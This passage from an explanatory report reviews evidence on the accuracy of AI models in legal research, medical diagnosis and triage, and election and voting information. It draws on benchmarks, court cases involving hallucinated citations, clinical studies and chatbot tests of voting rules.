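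The two largest vendors, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, chose not to take part in the Vals study and gave no reason. A third company, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before the results were published, saying that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Companies that expect to do badly have the most reason to stay away, so a voluntary test probably makes the industry look better than it is. The study is good evidence that some AI tools can match lawyers at research, but it did not test the tools that most American lawyers already have.

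### Whole assignments

Much legal work consists of longer assignments in which the lawyer has to find the questions as well as answer them. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released a test of such work in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks from 24 practice areas. Each task gives the model a short instruction, like one from a partner to a junior lawyer, and a folder of documents, some of them irrelevant.

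One task concerns the $458 million sale of a fictional software company. Some of its contracts have clauses that take effect if ownership changes, such as one that ends a license's exclusivity. The model must find these clauses, estimate how much money is at risk and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The grading sheet has 57 items covering nine legal problems hidden in the files.

The model passes a task only if its work meets every item. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report which catches eight of ten risks is incomplete, not 80% useful, because either of the missing risks could change the economics of the deal. This is the right standard for work that goes straight to a client, but it is too strict for a first draft, which can have two faults and still save a lawyer many hours, provided the lawyer can find them.

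Two organizations run the test on a private set of 120 tasks. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon leads on its version, passing 27.08% of tasks although it meets 96.3% of the individual criteria. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also checks each document against the files the model was given, and a task scores zero if the document contains a hallucination that would mislead the reader on a point of substance. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads on that version, passing 20.8% of tasks and meeting 94.4% of the criteria.

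These scores are low but rising. When the firm launched an earlier version of the benchmark in July, the best model passed 14.2% of tasks and 13 of the 28 models passed none (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026). The tasks and graders have changed since, so the two sets of scores don't show exactly how much the models have improved.

Comparing the six models that appear on both leaderboards gives a rough idea of how much hallucinations hurt performance. The table uses each model's Artificial Analysis result at its highest listed effort setting.

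| Model | Tasks passed (Vals) | Tasks passed (Artificial Analysis) | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The two OpenAI models rarely hallucinate and score about the same on both versions. Muse Wonder Full, Qwen4 Max and Grok 4.7 hallucinate much more often, and they score roughly half as high on the version where hallucinating loses all credit as they do on the other. This pattern is only suggestive, because Fable 5.2 doesn't fit it, the two versions also use different software and graders, and Vals warns against comparing them. With 120 tasks, chance alone can move a score by several points.

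The last column also suggests that general-knowledge scores are a poor basis for choosing a legal tool. Fable 5.2 has the best net score on AA-Omniscience, but on these legal tasks it averages three material hallucinations per four tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses on most of the closed-book questions it can't answer correctly, but when given the documents, it produces about one material hallucination per 17 tasks.

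### What the court record can show

Court decisions show errors that got past the people who were supposed to catch them. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca for personal injury used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these cases, the man's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel concluded that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*) and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

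Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, since April 2025. It lists four cases earlier than *Mata*, in Brazil, Australia, Britain and the state of Maine. The database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software company. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives a total of 2,334 on 23 November.

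We can't calculate an error rate from this total because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from another software company, Clio, divides an earlier US count by the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. With 1,492 US decisions, the figure would be one per 27,000. If people used AI in only 5% of those cases, and courts noticed and wrote about one in ten bad filings, then about one in 134 cases involving AI would have contained a hallucination. Both assumptions are guesses, and together they raise the estimated rate about 200-fold.

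Charlotin's database is also incomplete. It includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions at Charlotin's discretion. If a lawyer withdraws a bad brief in time, the parties settle, or nobody looks up the cited case, there is usually no decision to record. Errors in contracts and private advice may never reach a court. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) is a separate British list, which reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October. Charlotin's database can also count the same matter more than once. Two entries for 23 January 2026 appear to be the same Maryland case with the defendant's name spelled differently.

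Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer. Of 50 entries in Charlotin's list for 13 to 26 January 2026, 30 concerned people representing themselves, 18 concerned lawyers, one a prosecutor and one a judge. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that those responsible most often used chatbots. The cases are therefore better evidence about general chatbots used for legal questions than about the tools that publishers sell to law firms.

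Some people may not realize they are relying on a model. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an invented case to the High Court. According to the report, as quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the reference came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin, who considers the total small, largely attributes the decline to better models and tools. Rising use makes that explanation more plausible, because without better tools the number of cases should have grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

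However, part of the fall is probably due to a delay in recording decisions. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, over 200 more than the database contained at the end of 2025. Charlotin evidently finds many decisions months after they are issued, so the counts for the latest quarters will grow too.

The errors may also have become harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations. *Benchmarking Legal Hallucination Detection* tested automatic checkers on excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. The best checker reliably found cases that didn't exist but struggled with misquotations and with real cases that the brief misrepresented. If models now invent fewer cases and misdescribe more real ones,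 the number of recorded incidents could fall faster than the number of errors.

### *United States v. Farris*

A case from April 2026 shows what these less obvious errors look like in a professional tool's output. John Farris had pleaded guilty to federal charges in Kentucky. The trial judge increased his offense level under the sentencing guidelines because he had played a leading role in drug trafficking, and Farris appealed. He could not afford a lawyer, so the court appointed Steven Howe to represent him at public expense.

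In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), the judges became suspicious when they saw that Howe's main brief had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform. The judges checked the citations and found that the briefs cited only real authorities, but three of the quotations did not appear in the sources given for them, or anywhere else the court could find.

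The briefs also misdescribed two of the court's own earlier decisions. The main brief stated that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did throw out an increase, but because of how the trial judge had counted the participants, an issue that had nothing to do with Farris. The brief quoted *Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although that defendant had admitted to being a director and supervisor.

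The court ordered Howe to explain himself. He replied that a member of his staff had uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and that he had then spent six hours adding to it. He did the same for the reply brief. He had not used the program for an appeal before and was unfamiliar with it. He admitted that he had not properly checked the draft and accepted full responsibility. Nobody had disciplined him before in his 40-year career.

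The judges acknowledged Howe's candor but called his conduct inexcusable. The cases were real, but the judges did not accept that as an excuse because the quotations were false and the arguments misleading. They also did not excuse him because the tool came from a trusted publisher, and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues on that point. They refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. They also blocked access to his briefs and ordered the appointment of a new lawyer, who would have to start again.

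### Who pays for the error

Howe lost his fee and perhaps his reputation. Farris, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence. The public paid for a second lawyer and for the time the judges spent investigating Howe. Thomson Reuters was not a party to the case, and the court did not order it to do anything.

There is good reason to hold the lawyer responsible, since lawyers already have a duty to verify what they file, whoever or whatever drafted it, and can do so by reading the cases. Checking twenty citations at ten minutes each would take a little over three hours, about half the time Howe spent on his draft. But this rule puts little direct pressure on the vendor, the only party that can reduce the tool's error rate and the one best placed to know it. If a vendor advertises its tool as nearly free of hallucinations and pays nothing when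 a customer believes it, the vendor has less reason to find out whether the claim is true.

Penalties for lawyers vary widely. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court whose majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, over the objection of a judge who wanted sanctions. In the 50 entries from January 2026, courts issued warnings in 18 and made someone pay money in only four.

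The person who loses most is often someone who never used the tool. One of the January entries records that a court in Tel Aviv dismissed a claim in which a lawyer had cited an invented case, so the client lost the claim. The other side also has to pay its lawyers to search for decisions that don't exist. People who represent themselves risk losing their case rather than a law license. In Maine in 2023, a court dismissed the complaint of a self-represented litigant who had cited two fabricated cases, and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's legal fees.

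## How accurate are these models in medicine?

The best medical AI systems diagnose written cases more accurately than generalist doctors working alone, but there is much less evidence that they make patients safer. Clinicians in Nairobi made fewer errors when they had an AI safety check, though the study could not show that more patients recovered. Members of the public who consulted chatbots about medical scenarios did no better than people who used their usual methods.

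### Diagnosing written cases

In October 2026, Microsoft published a test of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) in *Science*. The program takes a language model through a diagnosis step by step. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians found it in 36% of cases when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they could not. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

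Most earlier tests gave the model a complete summary and a list of possible answers. In The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King of Microsoft AI says, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Microsoft's test makes the doctor or program gather the facts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which each case opens with two or three sentences, such as a report that a young woman has a sore throat and bleeding near a tonsil. The doctor or program can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

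A second model, the gatekeeper, has the case file and reveals a finding only when the participant asks for it. If the participant orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was a dead end. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and judged that none gave away the diagnosis. A third model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counts as correct, because a diagnosis that close would lead to largely the same treatment.

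MAI-DxO has one model play five roles, including one that argues against the leading theory and one that objects to wasteful tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, OpenAI's model o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, o3 asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitizer, confirmed the answer with a targeted test, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

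Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. In the 2025 version, o3 alone got 78.6% of the cases right, and MAI-DxO without a budget limit raised this to 81.9%. MAI-DxO had a larger effect on the average cost, which fell from $7,850 to $4,735. Memorization probably doesn't explain the scores, since the system did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended.

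The comparison with doctors is less fair than the one between models. The physicians worked alone, by text, on many cases they would normally have referred to a specialist. Their score rose by 14 points when they could use references, which the 2025 version had forbidden. Microsoft's system still led by 47 points on the journal cases, so the lack of references explains only part of its lead. Nobody has compared the system with a hospital team.

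The journal cases also include no healthy patients, so they can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. If a disease is rare, most of the system's positive diagnoses could be wrong, and some healthy people might then have biopsies or take drugs they don't need.

In a smaller study, researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, on the charts of 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department, according to M3 Global Research. They graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that 67% of the model's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct, against 55% for physicians, a difference of about nine patients. Hospital staff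 had already questioned and examined the patients and recorded the findings in the charts, so the model didn't have to get that information from a patient.

People ask medical chatbots for advice as well as diagnoses. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a reply should and shouldn't contain and assigning points to each item. A model grades the reply, and the score is the points earned, after deductions, divided by the maximum possible. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% at launch. HealthBench Professional also uses rubrics written by physicians, but it covers clinicians' work.

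Rubrics can penalize a dangerous error more than a trivial one, but a reply with a dangerous error can still score well. For example, if the maximum is 30 points, a reply that earns 28 but loses 8 for recommending a harmful drug scores 67%. A less thorough reply that earns 18 and contains nothing harmful scores 60%, though most patients would be safer with it.

### Recognizing emergencies

People with worrying symptoms at home often need to decide urgently whether to go to hospital. Triage is deciding how quickly a patient needs care, and under-triage is recommending less urgent care than the patient needs. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, in January 2026. A month later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

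Researchers tested ChatGPT Health on 60 short cases they had written, presenting each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. For each version, it had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also sent people with minor complaints to a doctor unnecessarily in 65% of responses, though never to the emergency department.

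The 64 emergency responses came from only two medical situations, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one version of the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". None of the 128 responses to a separate set of textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, under-triaged the patient. The 52% error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, but good evidence that it could miss the same emergency repeatedly.

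Irrelevant information also changed ChatGPT Health's behavior. In one case, a patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a link to a crisis line in all 16 versions of this case, but when the researchers added normal blood test results, which don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, the link disappeared from all 16.

How much of the under-triage came from the test itself? Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six other models. The original test had required a letter from A to D and forbidden clarifying questions. The researchers compared that format with messages written as a patient might write them. These are the results for the four emergency cases:

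| How the patient's message was written | How the model had to answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | One letter, with other required details | 17% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 21% |
| As a patient might write it | In its own words | 50% |

Every error in the last row was advice to see a doctor the same day. The graders had to place it in the 24-to-48-hour category because the scale's next category was the emergency department. Many replies also told the patient to seek emergency care if certain signs appeared. Some of the apparent failures therefore come from forcing such advice into four categories. But I would not attribute all of them to the scale, because a person whose breathing is failing may die before a same-day appointment.

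Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and the answer format did not always change the results in the same direction. In a separate experiment, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an asthma case of their own. It recommended emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

Other tests suggest that newer chatbots still miss some emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers respiratory problems, each model gave 50 responses to high-risk scenarios. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time. But half of those cases needed immediate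 emergency care, so a program that always recommended it would have scored 50%.

Asking a chatbot how confident it is does little to show whether its advice is sound. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 cases in which chatbots under-triaged an emergency, and they rated their confidence as high in all 23. They did the same for 96% of all their answers, so users could not have relied on the rating to tell good advice from bad.

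### When members of the public use a chatbot

All these tests give the model a well-described case. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when ordinary people have to describe the case themselves. The study gave 1,298 adults in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked them which health service the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used web searches or their own knowledge.

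| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right service about as often as the people with chatbots, and was significantly better at naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts show two reasons why the models helped users less than they could have. First, people often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all conversations. Second, people failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and users had little basis for choosing among them.

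The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people sent chatbots very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. But better medical knowledge alone could not have improved the results much, because the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario. A newer chatbot would have to ask better questions and make its main advice clearer. Finding out whether current chatbots do this well enough would take another trial with real people, because simulated patients were a poor substitute. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people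 did.

MAI-DxO also warrants caution because its gatekeeper answers every reasonable question accurately and in clinical language. The test therefore leaves out the step where many conversations in Bean's study failed.

### In working clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, where about half the clinicians had access to a tool called AI Consult. The tool used GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during the visit and display a green, yellow or red signal. The trained clinician could examine the patient and reject the tool's advice. Clinicians could ignore a yellow signal but had to read and acknowledge a red one before continuing.

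Independent physicians then reviewed records of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. According to the study, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14.

We can use these figures to estimate how often clinicians erred without help. Preventing one diagnostic error per 18.1 visits lowers the error rate by 5.5 percentage points. If that is a 16% reduction, the rate without help was about 35%. The same calculation gives about 55% for treatment errors. These rates are high partly because the reviewers counted problems such as a missing follow-up plan, many of which would have done no harm.

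The effect on patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a benefit of that size, because reliably detecting one would take answers from roughly 24,000 patients in each group, more than either group's total visits.

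Safety reports recorded no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. An audit of an earlier version also found no harmful advice in 99 visits with enough information to judge, but by the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as 3%. Staff from Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result, carried out the study. The measured reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians graded the visits and 22% when GPT-4.1 did.

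Clinicians had to request feedback from the earlier version of the tool. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and they sometimes ignored correct advice. Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically and adjusted the warnings so that they didn't appear too often. Penda's results therefore reflect the combination of the model, the warnings and clinician training, and a hospital that bought only the model could not expect the same benefit.

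Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO at Beth Israel hospital. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who independently evaluate the same patients. The study would test whether the system can get the facts from real patients, but not whether using it helps them recover faster.

### Transcripts and visit notes

Clinics also use AI to transcribe visits and draft the notes. An invented sentence in a note can do harm months later, because the next doctor may treat it as a record of what the patient said. Allison Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. They judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because the invented text added violence or false facts about people. The recordings were not of medical visits,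 so the rate in clinics could differ.

In a 2025 study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes that a language model had written from transcripts of medical consultations. They found invented content in 191 sentences (1.47%) and rated 84 of those errors as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. Fewer than one sentence in 150 had a major error, but notes averaged about 29 sentences, so if each major error was in a different note, nearly one note in five had one. The figures combine 18 ways of setting up the model, some much better than others, so a well-designed product could do better than the average.

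Asgari and colleagues also counted 286 major omissions in the notes, more than three times the number of major hallucinations. A test for hallucinations alone would miss these omissions. A doctor checking the note might miss them too, because nothing in the text would show that an allergy, for example, had been left out.

### From beating doctors to keeping patients safe

A system that beats doctors on written cases is not necessarily safe for patients. To get from one claim to the other, we would need at least these premises:

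- The cases resemble the patients who will use the system, including those with nothing seriously wrong.
- The system gets information from patients as complete and accurate as it got in the test.
- Its errors do no more harm than the doctors' errors.
- Patients or clinicians act on its good advice and reject its bad advice.
- The doctors in the test represent the care that patients would otherwise get.

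MAI-DxO's results don't establish any of these. The premise about harm is easy to overlook, but even a large lead in accuracy doesn't guarantee it. In the 2025 version of the test, a diagnosis in the right general category and one likely to lead to harmful treatment could both count as wrong. Suppose doctors are wrong in 64% of cases and a tenth of their errors are harmful, while the system is wrong in 17% and half of its errors are harmful. The doctors would then harm 6.4 patients in a hundred and the system 8.5. Nothing suggests that the real proportions are like this, and the system's errors could equally be the milder ones, but the accuracy scores don't measure how harmful the errors are.

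Care without AI is also unsafe, which is a good argument for using these models despite their errors. The physicians in Microsoft's test missed the diagnosis in over half of the typical emergency cases, and reviewers in Nairobi found errors in a large share of ordinary visits. Waiting for a system that never makes mistakes would leave patients exposed to those errors. A tool that introduced some mistakes could still be worth using if it prevented more harm than it caused. The Nairobi figures partly account for such mistakes, because the reviewers counted all the errors in each group, including any that the tool led clinicians to make.

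This argument is strongest for a tool like AI Consult, which researchers compared with the care patients would otherwise have received, and weaker for a chatbot that people use on their own. Someone with no access to a doctor might well be better off with a chatbot that misses one emergency in ten than with no advice at all. But most people in Bean's control group had the internet, and people given the chatbots of 2024 did no better than they did. The fairest test of current chatbots would repeat that comparison and record how many people with real emergencies go to hospital in time.

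## How accurate are chatbots on news, elections and personal finance?

Chatbots answer most questions about current events and voting correctly, but they give outdated rules, or rules for the wrong place, often enough to cause real trouble. More people use chatbots for these purposes than use legal or medical tools. A survey by the regulator Ofcom found that one in five Britons now uses AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). Usually no professional sees the answer before the person acts on it.

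### Answers that depend on place and date

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026. The charity put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (Disrupts, 2026) gives the number of models as five. Staff then annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions asked for simple facts and others concerned contested topics, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

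The annotators judged whether the chatbot's claims were accurate and current, whether it disclosed its sources and uncertainty, whether its answers stayed the same over time and when the question was reworded, and whether it treated civic questions fairly. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But some chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. In a few cases the answers were inconsistent, and one model became incoherent.

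Each model answered the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, producing about 1,540 answers per model. The benchmark is therefore useful for detecting answers that change from day to day, but 22 questions are a poor basis for estimating how often a chatbot is wrong in general.

Chatbots give outdated answers and misapply rules because the correct answer depends on place and date. A voter registration deadline, for example, differs between states and can change before each election. As with the Ohio tenant's appeal deadline, both the training text and the pages found by a search may still give the old rule. People make the problem worse when they leave out where they live, which they would not need to mention at their local election office.

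Such errors are hard to notice because the answer was once true, or is true somewhere else. For example, most adults in England pay for prescriptions, but nobody in Scotland does. Someone in Scotland who read that there was a charge could find an official page that seemed to confirm it.

### Voting rules in ten US states

The most detailed election study is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, by De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. They wrote 20 questions for each of ten states and, in mid-June 2026, asked six models each question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on, collecting 2,400 responses. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions, and the other five contained a false or misleading claim.

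Before grading responses to the ordinary questions, the researchers wrote full answers from official sources. A language model flagged possible faults in each response, and seven analysts then graded it. A response counted as accurate only if it was also complete. It was incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

In English, 71% of responses were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. The researchers consider the last two groups, 12% in all, capable of seriously misleading a voter. The models differed widely:

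| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | Under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | About 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | About 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Each figure is based on 150 responses, so its margin of error is five to eight percentage points. In English, the top two models' lead is too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the other four is unreliable.

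Across all six models, only 55% of Spanish responses were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong. Most of the drop from English came from omissions. When users asked in Spanish whether they could vote by mail, they got a complete answer only 42% of the time, 35 percentage points lower than in English. Failure to search may explain some of these gaps. Responses without citations, which the models probably wrote without searching, were complete only a third of the time overall and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish.

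A small error in a chatbot's answer can lead to someone's vote not being counted. In Arizona, if the signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file, the voter has a few days to confirm it. When asked about this deadline, every model except Gemini gave the old one of five business days after Election Day, but the 2026 deadline was five calendar days. Election Day was Tuesday, 3 November, so the deadline was Sunday the 8th, not Tuesday the 10th. A voter who trusted the chatbot could have confirmed their signature on Monday, a day too late. The current rule covers only elections from 2024 to 2026, so the right answer may change again.

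All six models also gave an outdated answer about Pennsylvania in at least one language. They stated that officials could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written the wrong one, though a court had ruled in 2025 that they could not. This error is less dangerous for someone who hasn't voted yet, since it only encourages care with the date, but someone who has already made the mistake might wrongly conclude that their vote is lost. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November.

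De la Fuente and colleagues distinguish two reasons for low scores. In Arizona even GPT-5.5 reached only 70%, and the models' scores were close together, which suggests that current information was hard for all of them to find. In North Carolina the scores ranged from 27% to 87%, so the information was evidently available, but some models used it much better than others. Better official websites would help with the first problem but not much with the second.

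Chatbots' answers also depend on how specific the question is. Utah requires four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the question was about this rule, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the exception. Voters who have never heard of the rule can't ask about it directly, and of 36 responses to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits and four of those explained the exception.

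These results probably overstate the national error rate, because the researchers chose states partly for their legal disputes and recent changes in the law. They also asked each model each question only once, so another run could give somewhat different scores.

### The October test and Anthropic's objection

In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) describes a larger test of 151,872 answers about 63 closely fought races. The test, which the nonprofit commissioned from the consultancy Dewey Square Group, continued until shortly before the midterm elections of November 2026. It covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

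In October, 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a story for the US broadcaster NPR. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example about the day of the election or a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

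Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which lets programmers send questions directly to a model without going through the app. The objection is reasonable, since companies often add election information to the app rather than the model. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would display voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works starting that fall. A test through the developer interface could miss such a feature.

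The testers replied that they had got comparable results from Claude's web interface. If they checked enough answers there, their reply meets most of the objection, because voters use the web interface. Claude scored poorly in the June study too, but that study can't settle the matter because de la Fuente and colleagues also used developer interfaces for every model except Meta's. Microsoft did not make the same objection and said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

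### Why other election studies got different results

*AI and Elections* (2026), by the US nonprofit States United, seems to contradict both of these tests. States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search routine questions about voter registration, polling places, dates and candidates. In September and October 2025, it collected 497 responses and found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, it found no errors in 402 responses.

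The improvement is probably real, but finding no errors in the second round is less impressive than it looks. During that round, Google began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists. By the rule of three, finding no errors in the remaining 323 is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 0.9%, assuming the responses were independent. The second round also covered only three states, compared with six in the first.

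States United counted omissions separately from inaccuracies, while the June study treated a harmful omission as a failure. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, but States United counted none of those answers as inaccurate. The June study also concentrated on unusual or recently changed rules, so a chatbot could almost always give the right date for a primary and still be wrong about how to correct a signature.

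When asked for the nearest polling place, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88.2% of responses, because the right answer depends on the voter's address. It did so in only 33.6% of responses to the other questions. Those answers also depend on where the voter lives and when the election is, so mentioning the website would be useful there too.

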